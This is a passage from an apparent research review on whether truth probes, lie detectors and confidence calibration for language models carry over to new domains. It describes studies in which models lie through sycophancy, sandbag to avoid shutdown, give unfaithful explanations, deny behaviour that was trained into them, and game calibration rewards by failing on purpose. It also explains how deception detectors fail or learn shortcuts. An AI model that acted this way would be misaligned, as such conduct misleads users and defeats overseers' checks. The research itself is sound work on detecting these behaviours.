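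Probes trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh always did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh task itself. Azizian and colleagues then used answers from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the other six probes, but this also did worse than a probe trained on that task. If each probe were a mixture of a general truth signal and a task-specific one, combining six of them should have strengthened the general part, so this result is some evidence against a strong general signal across these seven tasks.

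A developer could respond by approving an answer only when the probe's score is very high. Azizian and colleagues tried to approve fewer than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the probe's ordinary threshold, they approved 34% on average. The most cautious method approved 9% of wrong answers but only 24% of right ones.

Poulis and colleagues tested factual statements about a single subject, the locations of cities, and varied how much work it took to judge them. A probe trained on single facts transferred to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on an easier counting task, with only two names, had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-name version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on that version. The model had the information in linear form, but training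 on the simpler task didn't teach the probe to find it.

A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple factual tasks, so transfer from arithmetic to facts is possible. Yet probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. A change in difficulty within a subject can evidently hinder transfer more than a change of subject. But harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out an effect of length.

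Instructions can also change the direction a probe finds. For the simple factual tasks, asking "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the new probe's direction almost orthogonal to the one found without the question. The question also helped some probes transfer, raising the average AUROC of those trained on one-operation sums and tested on simple facts from 0.96 to 1.0. A developer who trains a probe on bare statements and then uses it in conversation has therefore changed the domain, even if the facts are the same.

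### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues looked for limits of another sort. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, and their statements covered five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as an inference from two premises;
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story;
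- ethical, meaning whether people generally regard an action as wrong.

Probes trained on any one of these transferred well to the other four. Azizian and colleagues had found little transfer between tasks, but their tasks required the model to work out its own answers, sometimes through long calculations. Ying and colleagues' statements were mostly short claims that a large model could recognise as true or false. A model also tends to give wrong answers where it lacks knowledge, so a probe trained on those answers may be detecting uncertainty as much as falsehood.

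The same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the sycophancy test, the model answered multiple-choice science questions, then saw them again with a biography describing the user as an expert who favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the user's option, its answer counted as a lie. Each lie had a control with the same question and biography, but in the control the user favoured the model's original answer and the model kept it.

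The model might also switch sincerely because it reasonably defers to a physics professor, in which case a truth probe should not flag the switch. Llama-3.3-70B switched more often when it was less confident, which is consistent with deference. But Ying and colleagues got similar results when they tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly or with high confidence, so deference probably isn't the whole explanation.

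In the expectation-inverted test, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. True statements defied this request, so Ying and colleagues labelled them as lies. A probe that detects only literal truth should rank these statements backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that detects whether the model is doing what the user expects should score near 1. A score near 0.5 suggests that the probes detect neither consistently. A probe trained on the inverted labels and tested on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.28, so it had apparently learned something about literal truth, with the sign reversed.

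Post-training appears to have made sycophancy harder to detect. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have had only pretraining, with chat models, which have also had post-training. Probes trained on the non-ethical truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, it was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. In the Qwen models, the drop appeared only with a more strongly regularised probe, so its size depends on the method. If this effect is general, a developer can't assume that a probe tested before honesty training will still work afterwards.

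Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all the variation in transfer with a modified cosine similarity. For probes w_A and w_B, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each direction. The formula gives little weight to directions in which the activations barely change. Take two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and activations whose variance is 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look almost opposite. The weighted version is 0.995, because the second dimension hardly affects either probe's score.

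The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Low ordinary cosines, such as those that Azizian and colleagues reported, are therefore weak evidence of separate truth signals. The failed transfers they reported are stronger evidence, because they measured transfer directly.

However, a developer can't use this formula to predict transfer to a subject whose answers haven't been checked. The formula equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the target data, and one of those probes is trained on correct answers from the target. A probe that agrees closely with an excellent target probe will naturally do well on the target too. So the formula can explain why a transfer succeeded or failed only after the target has been labeled.

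### A shared direction can exist without being found

Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe did well in every domain, including on both kinds of lie, so λ was small. Azizian and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result, in which a probe trained on all seven tasks together did only slightly worse than the task-specific probes.

Both results show that a single rule for all the domains exists, so the failed transfers show only that training without labels from the target domain often doesn't find it.

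A jointly trained probe can also do well when the model has no common truth signal. For example, the activations might have one number for truth in chemistry and another for truth in law, each of which stays at zero in the other subject. A probe that adds the two would be perfect in both subjects, so λ would be zero, but the probe would be useless in medicine if truth there had a third number. Azizian and colleagues found that joint training did about as well as adding the weights of the separately trained probes, which is what we would expect if the domains had separate truth signals.

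Ying and colleagues therefore tried to separate the general directions from the narrow ones. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this several times. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing these general directions, they could still train a probe for each domain that was accurate in that domain and close to chance in the others. They also erased the information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes on the others. Some of these probes transferred to certain domains but not to others, so there are also directions that only some domains share.

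A general truth signal could arise during ordinary pretraining. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true from false along a direction in its representations, because the reliability of the earlier text helped predict what came next. If so, truth in two subjects should have a common direction when texts that are reliable about one are usually reliable about the other. This condition is plausible for physics and chemistry textbooks, but less so for a user's opinion and the flattering reply to it.

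If there is such a signal, training on more domains should make it easier to find. In a simple model, suppose each subject has its own truth signal, which averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in other subjects. A general signal half as strong, +0.5 or −0.5, is present in every subject. A mass-mean probe then has the following AUROC in a subject it wasn't trained on:

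| Training subjects | With the general signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Adding training domains partly cancels the subject-specific signals but would not cancel a general truth signal. Transfer to an unseen domain should therefore improve with the number of training domains if a general signal exists, and stay at chance if it doesn't.

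Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, ran an experiment of this kind with 49 datasets covering 17 types of task. They reserved eight datasets from three types of task for testing. For LLaMA-2-7B-chat and logistic regression, average accuracy on the eight was as follows:

| Training data for the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions | 54.4% |
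| 41 datasets from the 14 other types of task | 69.2% |
| The same, plus other datasets of the tested type | 71.4% |
| All datasets, including the tested one | 79.1% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 65%. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, as expected if there is a general signal. The number of examples mattered much less, since ten from each dataset did about as well as 800.

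Training on more diverse datasets closed about 60% of the gap between the TruthfulQA probe and the probe whose training data included the tested dataset. Some of the remaining gap may have little to do with truth. More than half the improvement from 69.2% to 79.1% came from the two summarisation datasets. Liu and colleagues used language models to write false answers for most of their text-generation tasks, so a probe trained on those datasets could learn the style of the false answers.

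*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also found that diversity helped. In all five instruction-tuned models, probes trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth had a higher AUROC than probes trained on only one other dataset. In three of the models, the gains on science and common-sense questions were between 23 and 42 percentage points. This doesn't necessarily contradict Azizian and colleagues' finding that mixtures failed, because they compared mixtures with a probe trained on the target. A mixture can easily beat a probe trained on one other dataset and still lose to one trained on the target, as it did for Liu and colleagues. Azizian and colleagues' mixtures also had to work across both arithmetic and factual recall.

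Larger models usually do better in these tests, but the model family can matter more than size. In Liu and colleagues' tests, mass-mean probes' accuracy on unseen types of task was 70.5% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and 73.9% for the 13-billion one, but 77.1% for Mistral-7B. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far each probe beat always guessing the more common label, and how much of that margin remained when the probe was tested on another dataset. The Llama model's probes kept 81% of the margin. The Gemma model's probes did well on the datasets they were trained on, but on other datasets they did worse on average than always guessing the more common label, as did the Qwen model's. The paper connects Llama's result to a training stage for factuality and refusal that the developers of the other two models don't describe. With only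 three models, this explanation is tentative, but if it is right, developers can influence how general a model's truth signal is.

### What a probe's score may reflect

A high score can also come from a shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined tools that try to recognise when a model is making things up. One leading tool, ReDeEP, had an AUROC of 0.73 on RAGTruth, a dataset that combines three tasks. Its results on the separate tasks were much worse:

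| Task | Share of answers with hallucinations | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing text from structured data | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | | 0.73 |

The difference arises because hallucinations are far more common in the data-writing task, so a detector can score well on the combined set by recognising the task. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a classifier that flags every answer in that task and nothing else, and its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's method.

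All the methods then did badly on new data. When the researchers trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a logistic-regression probe had an AUROC of 0.51, Azaria and Mitchell's method had 0.55, and the other methods had between 0.48 and 0.52. This result is less encouraging than Liu and colleagues', but the training data covered only three tasks and offered an easy shortcut. An average over domains with different base rates can therefore make a detector look general when it has learned nothing about truth.

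Even a signal that transfers across domains may not represent truth. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates whether an answer is right from whether the model later judges it to be right, two properties that usually go together. The signal for the model's own judgement kept the same direction in all eight tests across domains, while the signal for actual correctness often reversed. This is disappointing for factual accuracy but more encouraging for honesty, since the model's later verdict may be a reasonable guide to what it believes.

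The remaining possibility is that probes detect what people commonly believe, which is close to rule B, the rule that follows a checker's approval. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that tests on their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief. Tests on TruthfulQA can, because its false answers are popular misconceptions. Probes trained on it transferred badly, performing near chance in Liu and colleagues' tests and scoring between 0.18 and 0.47 on one dataset in *The Confidence Manifold*. TruthfulQA also differs from the other datasets in format, so this doesn't prove that the other probes follow common belief. But most successful transfers come from statements on which rules A and B agree.

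### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe shows that a model's activations contain information about truth, but it can't show that the model uses this information to produce its output. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction, which is called steering, and check whether the output changes.

Marks and Tegmark showed models statements about Spanish words and asked for the label TRUE or FALSE. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scored the effect as 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as it would label real statements of the opposite kind. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the results included:

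| Probe | False made to look true | True made to look false |
|---|---|---|
| City locations and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City locations and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Probable and improbable text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The two probes trained on cities classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but one had a much larger effect on the model's output. The probe for probable text was generally a poor classifier of truth but still had a large effect. A probe's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the model uses the probe's direction. These experiments show that a direction learned from one topic can change how a model labels statements about another, which is evidence for a shared mechanism. They did not test whether the model would assert those statements itself.

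Ying and colleagues came closer to that. They took 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the change in log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces those odds by about 7%.

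These effects are small. They were larger (about +0.10 and −0.11) where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. Steering therefore changed the model's confidence without reliably correcting its mistakes. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones, and that only the narrower ones affect the model's output. That would fit the habit account even though a probe along the general direction works in every domain.

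The choice of test may also have disadvantaged the general direction. SimpleQA contains only factual questions, which resemble the data behind most of the domain-specific directions, while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one. Steering in conversations where the user pushes for a wrong answer would be a fairer test of whether a model has a general truth signal it could use but doesn't.

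## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lie they were not trained on

A lie detector has to judge whether a model believes what it says, whereas many truth probes judge statements that someone else wrote. If honesty is a single disposition, different kinds of lie should have something in common, such as a conflict between what the model believes and what it says, and a detector trained on some kinds should recognise others. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by training models to answer whether they had just lied.

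### Collecting and labelling lies

They built 12 settings that give a model a reason to lie, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The settings included:

- factual lies from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, such as a publicist denying a client's criminal conviction that the model confirms when asked neutrally;
- sandbagging, which means hiding an ability, for example by choosing a bad chess move after a warning that a high rating will lead to shutdown;
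- unfaithful explanations, in which a model picks a wrong option because a star marks it, then justifies the choice without mentioning the star;
- sycophancy, and a variant that tests whether a model judges a claim differently when the claim appears to be its own;
- role-play, such as continuing an essay that promotes a conspiracy theory.

As in Ren and colleagues' benchmark, a model's answer under pressure counted as a possible lie if it contradicted the answer it gave when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then reviewed these cases using the correct answers. This review changed about 25% of the labels, and 46% in the variant where the claim appears to be the model's own.

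Sycophancy shows why the first labels were unreliable. They counted any switch to the user's option as a lie, but a model guessing among four options will land on that option by chance a quarter of the time. The revised labels are uncertain too. A human annotator checked about ten examples in each of several categories, and GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on all ten for sycophancy, eight for factual lies and seven for unfaithful explanations. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate from about 44% to 97%.

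### Transfer followed surface similarity

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript ending in a question such as "Did you lie?" and answer A for yes or B for no. They trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and honest answers. On the trained kinds, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap.

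Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. A detector trained on a model's false denials of an ability involving ASCII text also worked well on chess sandbagging, where the model pretends to be worse at chess than it is. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging, and detectors trained on factual lies did not carry over to role-play lies, even though both kinds came from the same benchmark.

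Training on more kinds of lie at once did not help either, which is some evidence against a general signal. In the simple model of truth signals used earlier, training on six subjects instead of one would raise the AUROC in a new subject from 0.64 to 0.81. However, that model assumes that the labels mark the same property everywhere, which is doubtful for these lies.

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did better without any training. It reached 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts, compared with 0.46–0.80 for the largest Gemma-3 model, depending on the prompt and the kind of lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) likewise reports that asking a censored model to classify its own answer is a strong baseline. So a single rule can sort all these transcripts well, but the smaller models did not learn it from fine-tuning. That rule may not be about lying, since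 a large model may know the right answers or notice that a prompt pushes towards a false one. The labels also came from a language model that read the same transcripts, so part of the high score may be agreement between two similar models.

### Three explanations and the two accounts of honesty

One of the three explanations Hopkins and colleagues offer for the failed transfer is that the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In the star example, one process may pick the starred option while another writes an explanation from the question alone. The model would then be inventing a plausible reason rather than hiding the real one. This would explain why models detected lies better when asked about an assistant in the third person than when asked "Did you lie?", but a tendency to stay in character would produce the same difference. If this explanation is right, the failure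 is not evidence against a single honest disposition, because a model with that disposition could still report only what it has access to.

Some of the lies may instead be reflexes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would play differently against someone who couldn't be fooled. A model that changes its answer whenever a user disagrees may be more like the dog. On the habit account, each such falsehood has its own cue, so there is no reason to expect a detector trained on one reflex to detect another. A model could still have a general disposition that applies only to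 the statements it deliberates about.

The remaining explanation is that the situation may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. In one scenario from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini played a secret service agent and wrote stage directions, as if for a story. Across that benchmark, Gemini almost always dropped its role when told it could. A contradiction between two answers can therefore be a sincere change of belief, a piece of fiction or a lie.

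If a model's beliefs change with its role, a model with a single honest disposition would give different honest answers in different roles. The labels that mark some of those answers as lies would be wrong, and a detector trained on them would learn to detect the change of context. In the examples that Hopkins and colleagues print, the honest answer and the lie in each pair follow different prompts, which makes that change easy to detect.

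Under two of the explanations, the problem lies in the labels, so the result is weaker evidence for the habit account than it first appears. It is still a problem for a developer who wants to train a detector on lies that people can check and use it on lies they can't, because the detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but were of little use on new ones.

### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues found a similar failure in 2025 with Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models produced in seven settings. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions did little better than chance on most of the datasets. A language model reading the transcripts did best overall, but it could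 not detect lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, because the transcript doesn't show what the model knows.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained new detectors on the benchmark's instructed lies, in which the system prompt tells the model to deceive. With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.99 on that kind of lie and 0.67 on others. For the Llama model, they transferred best to a game whose prompts can also tell the model to lie. They performed at chance (0.49) on "harm-pressure choice", in which a model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it otherwise answers correctly.

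As the training data grew beyond about 560 transcripts, detectors that read the model's activations kept improving on the kind of lie they were trained on but slowly got worse on other kinds. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors were fitting details of the training setting more closely.

Different kinds of lie may still share a signal. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that probes restricted to a few well-chosen directions of variation in the activations transferred almost as well as probes trained on the target domain. But measuring how well each direction separated honest and deceptive examples in either domain alone was not enough to identify the right directions.

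Some labels in Liars' Bench may also be wrong. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of the harm-pressure questions on a Gemma model, which often chose a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so deliberately, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check the answers marked as correct in harm-pressure choice. It disputed 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about (0.66 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.77. Wrong labels could therefore explain a mediocre score, but probably not one at chance.

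Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors carry over from lies requested by a prompt to lies instilled by training. They fine-tuned 13 models to behave in a hidden way and deny it, and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. A standard deception probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers. But the researchers had trained a new probe for each model and set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that threshold separated lies from honest answers poorly.

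One of their comparisons separates the effect of the kind of lie from the effect of how the model acquired it. Some of the models were fine-tuned to secretly assume that the user was a woman, or a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a prompt produced the same behaviour in a model without this fine-tuning, the standard probe still scored only 0.50, so it could not detect this kind of lie in either case. Another probe, trained on the model's activations as it answered "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version and much lower on the fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have been the obstacle for that probe.

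### Perfect transfer without a sign of lying

A high transfer score can mislead as much as a low one. In *Rift*, where probes transferred perfectly between subjects, every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A rule that flags any prompt containing the word "fiction" would also have scored 1.000 in all six transfers, without using any information about the model's beliefs.

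*Rift* also reports tests between two formats, the role-play prompt and a bluffing game in which the model invents its own lie. The average AUROC fell to 0.87 within a model family and 0.82 between families. These scores are much more informative, but they still don't isolate lying, because both prompts ask the model to mislead someone.

Fine-tuning can produce a similarly misleading signal. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) made two copies of each of five models and trained one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari then trained probes to tell the copies apart by their activations on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For four of the five models, the same probes had AUROCs of 0.99–1.00 on exam questions in subjects from philosophy to physics.

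The probes could have succeeded by detecting which copy of the model gave an answer, rather than a general signal of dishonesty, because all the wrong answers in the main experiment came from one copy and all the right ones from the other. Zolfaghari then trained two further copies of each model on random data that had nothing to do with honesty, and probes told those copies apart just as well.

The direction that separated the unrelated copies was almost orthogonal to the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the honesty signal is distinct. The evidence is weak, because any pair of copies may differ along its own direction. When the questions were reworded, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The copies in that test were trained with different settings, which may explain part of the fall.

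Detectors that read only text can also learn to recognize which model wrote a text instead of whether it is deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that one such detector caught 89% of sandbagging when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but 2% when both came from the same model. The detector could also tell two models apart when both were honest.

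### What a sound test holds constant

A sound test keeps whole kinds of lie out of training, and makes the lies and honest answers as alike as possible in everything except honesty:

| Difference between lies and honest answers | What a detector may learn | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format or length | To recognise the prompt | Use matched prompts for both, and test on lies from a new format |
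| The model, or its fine-tuning | To recognise the model | Take both from the same copy, and check that the detector can't separate two honest models |
| Wording of the reply | To recognise typical phrases | Compare lies and honest answers with identical wording |
| Correctness | To recognise false statements | Include honest mistakes |
| Share of lies in each setting | To recognise the setting | Score each setting separately |

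Researchers also need to check what the model believes in the situation where it gives each answer, or at least in several others. Cooney and colleagues' gender experiment suggests one way to do this without asking the model directly. They had the models translate sentences into French, where the form of a word can depend on the speaker's gender, and looked at which form the models chose.

Wording is a strong cue to lying in Liars' Bench. In the setting where models deny knowing hazardous answers, 125 of the Llama model's 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest answers. A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest answers, for an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by comparing only replies that read "I do not know the answer," some of which were lies and some true.

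They built a direction in each model's activations from questions it could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. On the identically worded replies, this direction had an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama and 0.84 for Mistral, above the 0.73 and 0.76 that random directions rarely exceeded. It narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. So the activations of at least two models seem to contain some sign of a false denial that doesn't depend on its wording. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so even this test doesn't fully separate what a model knows from what it was asked.

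## Calibration, abstention and factual accuracy in untrained subjects

A model that truthfully says it does not know an answer has recognised a limit of its knowledge. The same ability should let it say how sure it is when it does answer. Several research teams have trained models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, then checked those percentages in subjects absent from the training data.

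Stated confidence can be good in two separate ways. Its ranking is good if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Its level is good if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, which expected calibration error measures. Good ranking is enough for choosing which of ten answers to double-check, but deciding whether to act on a single answer requires a good level too.

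### Why the level fails first

Suppose a model rates its own answers using a signal like the truth signal described earlier, which fires on 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones in every subject. In the source domain, half of the model's answers are right, so the odds that an answer is right start at 1 to 1. When the signal fires, it multiplies those odds by 4, making them 4 to 1, or 80%. A model trained there learns to assign 80% confidence when the signal fires and 20% when it doesn't.

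In the target domain, only 20% of the model's answers are right, so the odds now start at 1 to 4. The same evidence multiplies them by 4, which gives 1 to 1, or 50%, but the model still outputs "80%".

| | Source: 50% right | Target: 20% right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that trigger the signal | 50% | 32% |
| Of these, share that are right (model says 80%) | 80% | 50% |
| Of the rest, share that are right (model says 20%) | 20% | 6% |
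| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.19 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The confidence level is wrong for every answer, but the ranking hasn't changed, because AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

This kind of error is easy to correct. Subtracting ln 4, about 1.39, from the log-odds of every confidence turns 80% into 50% and 20% into 6%. The developer needs only one new number, the share of answers that are right in the target, and can estimate it to within about four percentage points by checking a random sample of 100 answers. A correction that keeps the answers in the same order can't fix a poor ranking, because it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

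The example assumes that the signal is equally informative in both domains. If the signal is more random in the target domain, the ranking also gets worse.

### The 2022 evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* found roughly this pattern. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions from a model with 52 billion parameters, and trained it to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. They then tested these predictions on other tasks and reported the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better, and errors in either the ranking or the level of confidence raise it. Always answering "50%" scores 0.25.

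| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on this task too | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

On arithmetic, the model trained on trivia ranked the questions almost as well as the one trained on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. On story completion, it gave everything a low probability and would have done better by always saying "50%". Most of these errors were underconfidence, the opposite of the error in the worked example, so a developer can't assume that a model will be overconfident in a new subject.

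Training on the three other tasks as well as trivia raised the AUROC on math word problems from 0.62 to 0.75, even though neither training set included such problems. However, the model also went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. Larger models ranked questions better in new domains than smaller ones did.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wild guess costs nothing, so the model learns to guess and has no reason to admit it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer, discusses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. Its reward, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

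R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

They prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a chance q, the penalty averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for likelier answers. For example, it is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

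The reward must include both the correctness term and the calibration penalty, in the right proportions. With the penalty alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns a perfect 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained a small model this way, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. They also tried restoring the correctness reward and doubling the penalty. A real attempt with probability p of being right then has a best expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gains by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. On one set of reading questions, accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% after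 training for correctness alone. Models trained on such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated but withholds answers that the model would sometimes have got right.

The proof covers only the questions the model trains on, and it assumes the grader's verdicts are correct. If the grader makes mistakes, the model learns to state the probability that the grader will approve its answer, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct.

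Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, school and competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

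| Training | HotpotQA: AUROC | Calibration error | Six other datasets: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, plus a separate confidence classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration in the untrained subjects worse than before any training. RLCR roughly halved the calibration error there. Its confidence scores ranked answers almost as well on the six new datasets as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error was seven times as high, much as we would expect from the base-rate example. One sign that the model was still overconfident is that its confidence in conflicting answers to the same question added up to about 100% on HotpotQA but more than 100% elsewhere.

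The separate classifier was a second language model that read the first one's answers and predicted which were right. It ranked them nearly as well as RLCR did on HotpotQA but clearly worse in the new subjects. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model judging its own answers can draw on the same internal representations that produced them. Written reasoning about uncertainty also helped, but less than the reward did. Without such reasoning, the RLCR model's calibration error in the new subjects was 0.26, compared with 0.39 for a model with ordinary training that did write it.

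The ranking transferred less well from mathematics. A model trained with RLCR on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on five other datasets. A confidence classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.55.

### From mathematics to trivia and science

A model may get most questions right in one dataset and almost none in another, and an average over both hides the difference. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, report each dataset separately. Their method asks the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve a question like this one, and training compares that estimate with its success rate over several attempts. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right. They trained two models on mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested the second estimate on TriviaQA, GPQA (graduate-level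 multiple-choice science) and SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts).

| | Accuracy, 7B model | AUROC | Calibration error | Accuracy, 30B model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 78% | 0.81 | 0.03 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.81 | 0.08 | 57% | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.59 | 0.09 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.67 | 0.30 | 5% | 0.67 | 0.40 |

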